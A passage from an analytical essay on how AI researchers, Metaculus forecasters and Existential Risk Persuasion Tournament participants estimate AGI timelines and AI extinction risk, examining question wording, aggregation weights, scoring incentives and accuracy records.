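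That answers the charge, but people who can't remember thinking about a subject have no estimate to report and have to come up with one on the spot. Many of them may type 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". If so, the groups match because researchers use percentages in the same way, and the match is little evidence about AI.

Other results fit this suspicion. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys and the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Adding a 100-year deadline to the question lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. That could be reasonable if respondents think nearly all the danger falls within that time, but they may also have paid the deadline little attention. And of the two versions of the extinction question, the one with the narrower cause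 got the higher answer.

A related worry, which stems from the lightning-odds experiment with members of the public, is that people write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts to write a tiny number. And if reflection lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower ones, but their median was 9%.

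The 9% should be interpreted with care because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In one table in their appendix, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability above 10%, but in the next table, the median for those who had thought more is 5%. The tables cannot both be right if they describe the same people.

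Grace's arguments show that respondents who answered 5% didn't mean something like one in a million, but not that they could tell 5% from 2% or 15%. Someone who has never considered the matter probably can't. A policy analyst who multiplies the 5% by eight billion lives is treating a rough verbal judgement as a measurement. Grace claims less for the answers, which the AI Impacts FAQ describes as rough estimates, useful mainly for countering the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey is strong evidence against that claim, whether the true median is 2% or 10%.

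### Human-level AI in 2047 or 2116

The survey's dates for human-level AI depend even more on wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

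Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which produced a smooth curve showing the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. They then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

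| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 1,714 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 774 |
| Gap | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years | |

In every round, the date given for when machines could do every occupation was about seven decades or more after the date for when they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It should not be later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

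Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or answered about adoption despite being told not to. The order of questions could matter too. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. People who have just thought hard about the most difficult job to automate will probably give a later date.

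A smaller change, in the format of the question, also shifted the dates. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half did the reverse. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group reached even odds after 17 years, or about 2040, and the second after 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate.

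Anyone who quotes "2047" is therefore choosing among at least four dates from a single survey. Changes over time are more reliable than any one date, because both rounds used the same wording and its effect should largely cancel out. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date became 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Adding four new venues doesn't seem to explain the shift, since authors from the original two held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. Researchers evidently came to expect human-level AI sooner without becoming more worried, at least on the extinction questions, where the medians were identical in both years.

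### Other large surveys

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome, according to AI Impacts. Their question was similar to the one AI Impacts used, but not identical. The AI Impacts median was 5% both before and after that survey, so the difference in wording is a more likely explanation for the lower figure than a temporary drop in concern.

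A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but its response rate was only 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. AI Impacts also objects that the team did not clearly explain how it chose the population, reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. Grace is comparing a rival survey with one of Grace's own, but the objections are specific. The extra 1,500 respondents do not make up for the low response rate, because a larger sample does not correct for any differences between the 4% who replied and the 96% who didn't.

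The London team instead asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". The team also thinks "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of researchers' opinions in public debate (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

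The London and AI Impacts results can both be true. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, because disinformation is already here. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The London result suggests that extinction isn't the first thing on most researchers' minds, which makes it more likely that many people who typed 5% for AI Impacts had no number in mind before they saw the question.

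*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This survey is the newest and the hardest to use, because Sandle's summary omits the organiser, sample size and response rate.

The nearest earlier figure comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of 675 respondents, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. The rise from 35% to over half in three years may not reflect a large change of opinion in the profession, because the 2023 question had no option to stop and asked about optimism rather than policy. Recruitment could account for the rest of the difference. If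 researchers could tell from the invitation that the new survey was about slowing AI down, those who wanted a slowdown had the most reason to open it.

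## Metaculus questions on when advanced AI will arrive

The latest published answers from the AI Impacts survey date from October 2023, so people who want a more recent estimate of when AGI will arrive often quote Metaculus instead. Metaculus is a forecasting platform that anyone can join, and its combined figures change whenever users revise their forecasts. According to its FAQ, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the physicist Anthony Aguirre started it, and Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety.

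Metaculus users answer a yes-or-no question by moving a slider to a probability, and a question about a date by shaping a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus combines users' latest forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and leaves out AI bots by default. A newcomer's forecast counts as much as the most accurate user's. Metaculus also used to publish a second figure that gave more weight to people with good records, but retired it in November 2024.

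### How Metaculus rewards accuracy

All the scores on the site derive from the logarithm of the probability that a user gave to whatever happened. For yes-or-no questions, one version, the Baseline score, works out as

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

so 50% earns nothing and near-certainty in the right answer earns almost 100. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why honesty pays. Suppose a user believes that an event is 80% likely. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, an average of 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = 28. A forecast of 90% would average only 21, because the rare miss costs 232. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. A second version, the Peer score, measures how far a user beats the others on the same question, and Metaculus uses it to divide the cash prizes in its tournaments.

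Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, so that the first few answers don't anchor the rest. After that, users can see the median and quartiles before they answer, as *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) describes. The hidden period can be very short. On the main question about human extinction, it seems to have lasted one day in November 2017, so nearly all of the roughly 1,800 people who have answered could see the community prediction first.

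### The two AGI questions

Most of the AGI dates that people quote from Metaculus come from two questions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* summarises the criteria for both. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which includes some of the original wording.

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
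|---|---|---|
| Mental tasks | Tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, such as the maths section of the SAT, read from images without explicit training | Expertise in many fields, hard intelligence tests, and a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges trying to expose the machine |
| Other tasks | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Robotic assembly work, learned from a demonstration or written instructions |
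| Required of both | One unified system that can explain what it does | One unified system that can explain what it does |
| Median date | 30 May 2028 | 15 April 2030 |
| Forecasters | About 1,700 | About 1,900 |
| Date of reading | June 2026 | 6 December 2026 |

The weaker question's criteria fall well short of AGI in the usual sense, since a system could pass every test on the list and still be unable to do most jobs. The stronger question also requires robotic skills, so an AI that outperformed people at all office work but lacked those skills would not settle it.

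The criteria are also easier to meet than those in the AI Impacts survey, which asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the survey's estimate was 2047, while the forecast on the stronger Metaculus question was October 2031. The 16-year gap therefore reflects different definitions as well as different people, and the two dates don't show how much is due to each.

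### From 20 forecasters to 1,700

The weaker question began with a tiny group. The Decoder traces its growth from about 20 forecasters to 747.

| Period | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050, about 20 forecasters | Not yet open |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026, 747 forecasters | October 2031 |
| 2026 | 30 May 2028, about 1,700 forecasters | 15 April 2030, about 1,900 forecasters |

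At most about 20 of the 747 people could have taken part at the start, so the 2050 and 2026 dates come from almost entirely different groups. Newcomers who already expected AGI soon may account for some of the 24-year change, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. Most of the change happened in the single year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the date in the AI Impacts survey, which recruits participants differently, moved 13 years earlier over roughly the same period.

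The 2023 median for the weaker question was January 2026, which was too early, since the question was still open that June. A median gives even odds that the event will come later, so one miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Since 2023, the median has moved 28 months later, but three years have passed, so the expected wait has shrunk from about two and a half years to just under two.

Forecasters on the stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), must have come to expect faster progress, even though their median date has hardly moved. The median was 4 April 2030 when 1,499 people had answered, and it is 11 days later now that 400 more have. The earlier forecast also gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 10 October 2026, and that date has passed without it. If forecasters had learned nothing else, they would have had to spread the remaining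 75% over later dates. The median would then have moved to the point that used to have 62.5% of the probability before it, around 2033 or 2034.

### How much a recent forecast counts

The count of 1,700 forecasters overstates how many people determine the median, because Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. According to its current FAQ, Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N), and gives the n-th a weight of e^√n. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) gives the same formula but applies it to one person's successive forecasts.

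The number of equally weighted forecasts that would carry as much information is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each forecast. If all the weights are equal, this comes to N. For Metaculus, integrals give a close approximation to the two sums:

Σ e^√n ≈ 2(√N − 1) e^√N

Σ e^(2√n) ≈ (√N − 0.5) e^(2√N)

Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives

effective number ≈ 4(√N − 1)² / (√N − 0.5).

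| Forecasters | Effective number after weighting |
|---|---|
| 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 34 |
| 747 | 103 |
| 1,700 | 159 |

For large groups the result is close to 4√N, so quadrupling the number of forecasters only about doubles the information. On a question with 1,700 people, the 200 who forecast most recently hold about 92% of the weight, and the half who forecast earliest hold less than 0.001%. The formula accounts only for the weighting, and errors that forecasters share would reduce the information further. It applies to a weighted mean and is only approximate for a median.

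Discarding old opinions is still sensible. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested recency weighting on 899 resolved questions and found that it improved the Brier score of the mean forecast from 0.138 to 0.122. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The Metaculus figure may still lag a little behind the news on the most popular questions, where *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found a slight tendency for changes to be followed by more in the same direction.

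The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so if nobody has made a forecast for three years, three-year-old forecasts still get the most weight. Metaculus now withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user renews it or changes the setting. That takes about five weeks on a one-year question, but about 18 years on the stronger AGI question, which runs from August 2020 to December 2199.

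### Who forecasts

*On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) puts the number of Metaculus forecasters at about 15,000. Metaculus collects no demographic data on them, so nobody can compare them with AI researchers or the public. Grace and colleagues made that kind of comparison for their own survey by looking up people who hadn't answered it. A Metaculus staff member, christian, has announced the first user survey in nearly three years, but it too relies on volunteers.

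Metaculus' recruitment drives offer some clues about who its forecasters are. Metaculus (2025) reported more than 17,000 registrations for a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater, and more than 3,000 forecasters in a series run with Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander's readers have probably met the arguments for short timelines more often than most people. The "key factors" listed on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* include a November 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", so at least some of the crowd's evidence is another group's forecast.

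A minority of users make most of the predictions. In the epidemic forecasts that *On Optimality* studied, 39 people made an average of ten predictions each, but the median was three. The less active half therefore made at most about 60 of the roughly 400 predictions, and the other half made at least 85%. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), 442 people made 1,275 predictions, including updates, or about three each.

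Metaculus counts only each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones, so the people who return most often have the most influence on the AGI date. With 1,700 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 1.2% of the weight, some 20 times an equal share. A user can keep a forecast recent by clicking a button to reaffirm it unchanged, which Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* notes has no effect on the user's own score.

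Other users have a reason to answer without much thought. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that, under a relative form of the Brier score, someone who knows nothing about a question does better by copying the community forecast than by not answering. It adds that people who copy seldom update, which slows the community forecast's response to news. Metaculus has since changed its scores and hidden the community forecast more often, though it acknowledges that copying can still earn "decent scores".

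### Questions about catastrophe and policy

The main extinction question has as many forecasters as the AGI ones, but more specific questions have far fewer.

| Question | Forecasters | Median | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | About 1,800 | 1% | October 2025 |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, will AI be the cause? | 384 | 30% | 2024 |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it cut the population by 95% or more? | 241 | 45% | 2024 |
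| Will humans be extinct five years after AGI? | 70 | 1% | 2024 |

The 1% forecast on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers every cause of extinction, so it isn't an estimate for AI. It may also be too high because of limits on what users could enter. Metaculus now accepts probabilities as low as 0.1%, but *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* describes a time when users couldn't go above 99%, which would have made 1% the lowest possible answer. A user who thought the chance of extinction was one in a million would have had to enter a probability at least 10,000 times higher.

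The two conditional questions in the middle of the table come from a series named after Ragnarök, the end of the world in Norse myth. The middle half of the answers to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) ranged from 10% to 66.6%, and the middle half for Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) ranged from 13% to 86%. With answers spread that widely, the second question's median of 45% doesn't represent a common view. By August 2025, Metaculus showed the same question at 22%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that hundreds of people changed their minds, because the latest 16 of 241 forecasts carry about 40% of the weight.

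It is tempting to multiply these answers together. In October 2025 Metaculus gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If that counts as the global catastrophe, the chance that AI kills at least 95% of people is

0.33 × 0.30 × 0.22 = 2.2%,

or 4.5% with the older answer of 45%. But the three numbers come from different people at different times. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* includes a warning that Metaculus figures on related questions can be inconsistent for this reason. A single forecaster who answered all three would at least have to live with the product.

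Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* has a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. The mean would be about the same if 61 of its 70 forecasters had said 1% and nine had said 99%. A sceptic could quote the 1% and a worried campaigner the 13.2%, and both would be accurate. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) has 66 forecasters and a median date of 2046 for the last human death. That date applies only if AI causes extinction before 2300, and the question gives no probability of that. It would therefore be false to say that forecasters expect extinction in 2046.

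Even fewer people forecast on policy questions. In a June 2026 Metaculus listing, a group of 110 people gave a 5% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to limit AGI before 2030, and 29 people had forecast whether OpenAI will invoke its promise to assist a rival that is close to AGI. One pair of questions gave a median AGI date of May 2030 if three AI laboratories restricted their models' capabilities before 2026, and April 2028 if they didn't. A policy analyst could read this as a forecast that restraint would delay AGI by about two years, but it came from 15 people. The laboratories did not meet the condition, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast without scoring it.

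A small group of forecasters isn't necessarily inaccurate. A commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* asked how to trade crowd size against skill on a fixed budget, and had never seen good data on it. Fifteen careful people might do well on a question that they could learn from, but they can't learn from a question whose condition is never met.

### Rewards that come too late

Proper scoring works because people expect to receive the score. Metaculus averages each user's score over the whole period for which it planned to keep the question open, and counts zero for any time left after an early resolution. This stops people from gaming questions that can resolve early in only one direction, but it makes the reward for an AGI forecast tiny. If AGI arrives on 15 April 2030, the stronger question will have run for 9.6 of its 179 years, or 5.4%. The highest Baseline score for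 a date question is 183 points, so a perfect forecast held since the first day would earn

183 × 0.054 ≈ 10 points.

The median score on all resolved questions of this type was 14 when Metaculus last calculated it, in November 2023. A user who wants points would do better to spend time on most other questions. Metaculus awards accuracy medals for several time periods, but the points that determine its medal rankings halve every year, which also favours questions that resolve soon.

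Extinction is worse, because the scoring rule stops being proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is q and enters p. If people survive, the forecaster's score depends on log₂(1 − p). If they don't, nobody is left to receive a score. The reward that the forecaster can expect to enjoy is therefore

(1 − q) × 100 × (1 + log₂(1 − p)),

which is highest when p is as low as the site allows, whatever the value of q. Someone who believes 30% and someone who believes 0.01% both do best by entering 0.1%.

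The incentive to lower an answer is weak, though. Over the full life of the question, going from 10% to 0.1% would gain about 15 points, and going from 1% to 0.1% would gain 1.3. The points would be awarded in January 2100, when few of today's users will be alive. Most people who answer such a question presumably do so because the subject interests them, and they may well be sincere, but they get no correction if they are wrong. Metaculus distinguishes its questions from opinion polls because forecasters build up a record of accuracy. They can't build one on extinction, so their answers to that question amount to a poll of volunteers.

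### The record on AI questions

Metaculus's record on AI questions that have already resolved is better evidence for its forecasts. In its own analysis, Metaculus found a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time. That baseline is very easy to beat, because many events are plainly unlikely. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* used a harder comparison, a simple rule based on how often similar questions resolve positively, and found a score of 0.210 for the Metaculus community against 0.248 for the rule.

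The Metaculus community has forecast AI questions only slightly better than chance. Its Brier score of 0.207 is what someone would get by giving 54.5% to the correct answer every time. For all questions that resolved in 2021, the community scored 0.108, equivalent to giving the correct answer 67%. This doesn't prove that the forecasters are worse at AI, because AI questions may be harder, or the site's question writers may have picked ones with more doubtful outcomes. But the community's good general record shouldn't be used as evidence that its AGI dates are reliable.

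Defenders also point out that the combined forecast is usually more accurate than individual members' forecasts. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, found that the full community generally outperformed a small selection of the site's top forecasters. This is a reason to prefer the median of April 2030 to any one user's date. The argument depends on mistakes cancelling out, which requires that the group not be "biased in the same way", a condition Metaculus includes in its FAQ. Resolved questions about next year's models can't test that condition for AGI, because a crowd could judge each new model well and still share a mistaken view of how many more steps remain before AGI.

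## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Metaculus has no good way to reward a forecast about extinction. In 2022 Philip Tetlock's research team tried another method in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid forecasters for persuading one another and for predicting one another's answers. The organisers could judge both without waiting for 2100. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

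### How the tournament worked

In a public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers sought people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They also wrote to laboratories, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history.

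The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 172 questions. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report that relies on the tournament's forecasts, says participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

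For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers promised prizes for accuracy. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters give their own probability and also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will answer. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 5% but expects the median superforecaster to say 1% enters both numbers, and is scored on how close the 1% is to the superforecasters' actual median. The organisers hoped that the best way to predict a careful group's answer would be to think carefully about the question.

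But knowing the group being predicted also improves a forecaster's reciprocal score. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report that superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may have little to do with insight into AI. Reciprocal scoring also does not reward forecasters for their own long-range probabilities.

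### Who took part

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's own pages reverse these numbers, including Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and the post by Hadshar. The tournament's working paper lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, for a total of 80. Hadshar's post also has a table showing that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. Williams, who wrote with the institute about the tournament's findings on another subject, gives the correct numbers.

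Most of the experts were not AI specialists. The 3% median for AI extinction comes from 29 of the 32 AI specialists, and the 0.38% median comes from 88 of the 89 superforecasters. The institute reports the other experts' answers on AI separately.

According to a reader's comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. That would be about 17 of the 88 superforecasters. If their median still covers all 88, it seems to include forecasts by people who missed the later debates.

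The same reader suspects that the experts who signed up were unusual. Superforecasters make forecasts as a hobby or a job, but an expert who spends months debating existential risk with strangers may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Nobody tested this, but the working paper warns that the experts may not represent their fields, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Twenty-nine volunteers can't show what AI researchers in general believe, so the tournament is more useful for seeing what happens when two well-prepared groups disagree.

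### The estimates for 2100

The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They defined AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Median forecast | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
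| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament's extinction question is narrower than the AI Impacts survey's question, which also covers a world in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines. This difference may be part of the reason the tournament's experts gave 3% and the survey's respondents 5%.

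The experts' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for AI catastrophe is about six times as high. But dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives similar results, 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. A ratio of two medians isn't any one forecaster's opinion, but it suggests that the groups had roughly similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone, and disagreed mainly about whether the catastrophe would happen.

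People easily confuse these figures with the medians for extinction from any cause, which were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, mixed them up when speaking from memory. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he gives 6% and 1% as the estimates for AI, shortly after correctly giving them as the medians for any cause.

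Forecasts also varied widely within each group. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters and 21 of the AI experts answered a follow-up questionnaire. Their median tournament forecasts were 0.225% and 2%, respectively, so leaving out the ten superforecasters and eight experts who did not answer lowers each group's median by a third or more. The median was 0.24% among the five AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. It was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth.

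When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so despite their low estimates for AI and their view that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Hadshar and the institute suggest that forecasters considered AI underfunded relative to its risk.

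### Why months of argument changed so little

The organisers hoped the two groups would learn from each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side "materially moved the other's views" in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

Some participants blame the format for how little forecasters' views converged. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one describes a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", where feedback on a forecast could take more than a week, and by then the forecaster had forgotten the details. Another thinks tiredness contributed and wonders whether strong team identities made people stubborn. Better debates might have helped a little, but a follow-up with 22 people who spent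 far longer on AI alone also ended with very little convergence.

The forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage that another commenter quotes. If both sides expect much the same events over the next few years, those events can't do much to show which side is right.

The follow-up questionnaire indicates that they disagreed more about timing. It included a question on the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

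| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Agreeing on AGI narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts only a little. Moving the deadline back by a century narrowed it much more, because the superforecasters' estimate tripled while the experts' barely rose. Many superforecasters apparently think AI could end humanity but would take longer. These numbers call for some caution, because only 23 experts answered the conditional questions and the questionnaire defined extinction less precisely than the tournament did.

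The disagreement about AI may reflect a more general difference in outlook. People who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high probabilities for catastrophes from pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggests that participants may differ about how fragile the world is. Another possible explanation is that some people choose larger numbers than others for any unlikely event. In that case, part of the dispute is about how to use percentages, and arguments about AI would not settle that part.

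### Percentages and odds

In the institute's lightning-odds experiment with the public, such an effect was large for AI as well as for extinction in general. The 912 college graduates in the original survey, mostly from Britain and the United States according to Williams, gave extinction caused by AI by 2100 a median probability of 2%, between the medians of the two tournament groups. In the "1-in-X" follow-up, people first saw ten examples of probabilities, ranging from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

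Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement disagreed about what this means for the experts. One blamed the percentage format, arguing that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is "possible, but extremely unlikely" picks a number near the bottom of that range. Another thought the tiny probabilities among the examples had lowered the answers, and proposed testing the two explanations by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group more common events as odds. If the rare examples matter more, the first group would give lower answers.

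An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the tournament's forecasters were probably less susceptible, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. The first commenter agreed but pointed out that the effect could still be large. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, both far smaller reductions than the public's, their medians would have been about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the experts would have been the less worried group.

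The tournament's other answers weaken the claim that participants got stuck near the bottom of a familiar scale. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the experts' was 0.02%. Both groups were willing to enter numbers well below 1%, and both chose much larger ones for 2100. This doesn't show that they could tell 0.4% from 0.04%, and Karger concedes in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

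### Accuracy by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
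| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each group is treated as a single forecaster, the experts' probability for each outcome divided by the superforecasters' measures how strongly that outcome favours the experts. The four ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, the combined evidence would be the product of these ratios, about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, and if they amount to one question asked four times, the evidence is only about 3 to 1. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, so the experts understood AI progress better, but we can't tell by how much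 from four related questions.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both climate technology and AI, but only AI progressed quickly. Their more accurate AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology in their own fields.

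The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The public sample did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

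Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

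The organisers also found that the more accurate forecasters did not hold different views on extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither sceptics nor people who are worried can claim that the tournament's best forecasters share their view.

This result also undercuts an argument for the lower estimates. Participants who were good at reciprocal scoring gave lower probabilities of extinction, and earlier research had linked that skill to accuracy on short-range questions. If the skill also identified the better forecasters in this tournament, the more accurate participants should have given lower estimates.

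However, a near-zero correlation is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Thirty-eight questions, several of them closely related, measure a person's skill only roughly, which can hide a real correlation. Combining questions on different subjects could also hide one. For example, someone who expects all technology to advance quickly would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones, and might also worry more about AI.

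### Which groups foresaw recent AI progress

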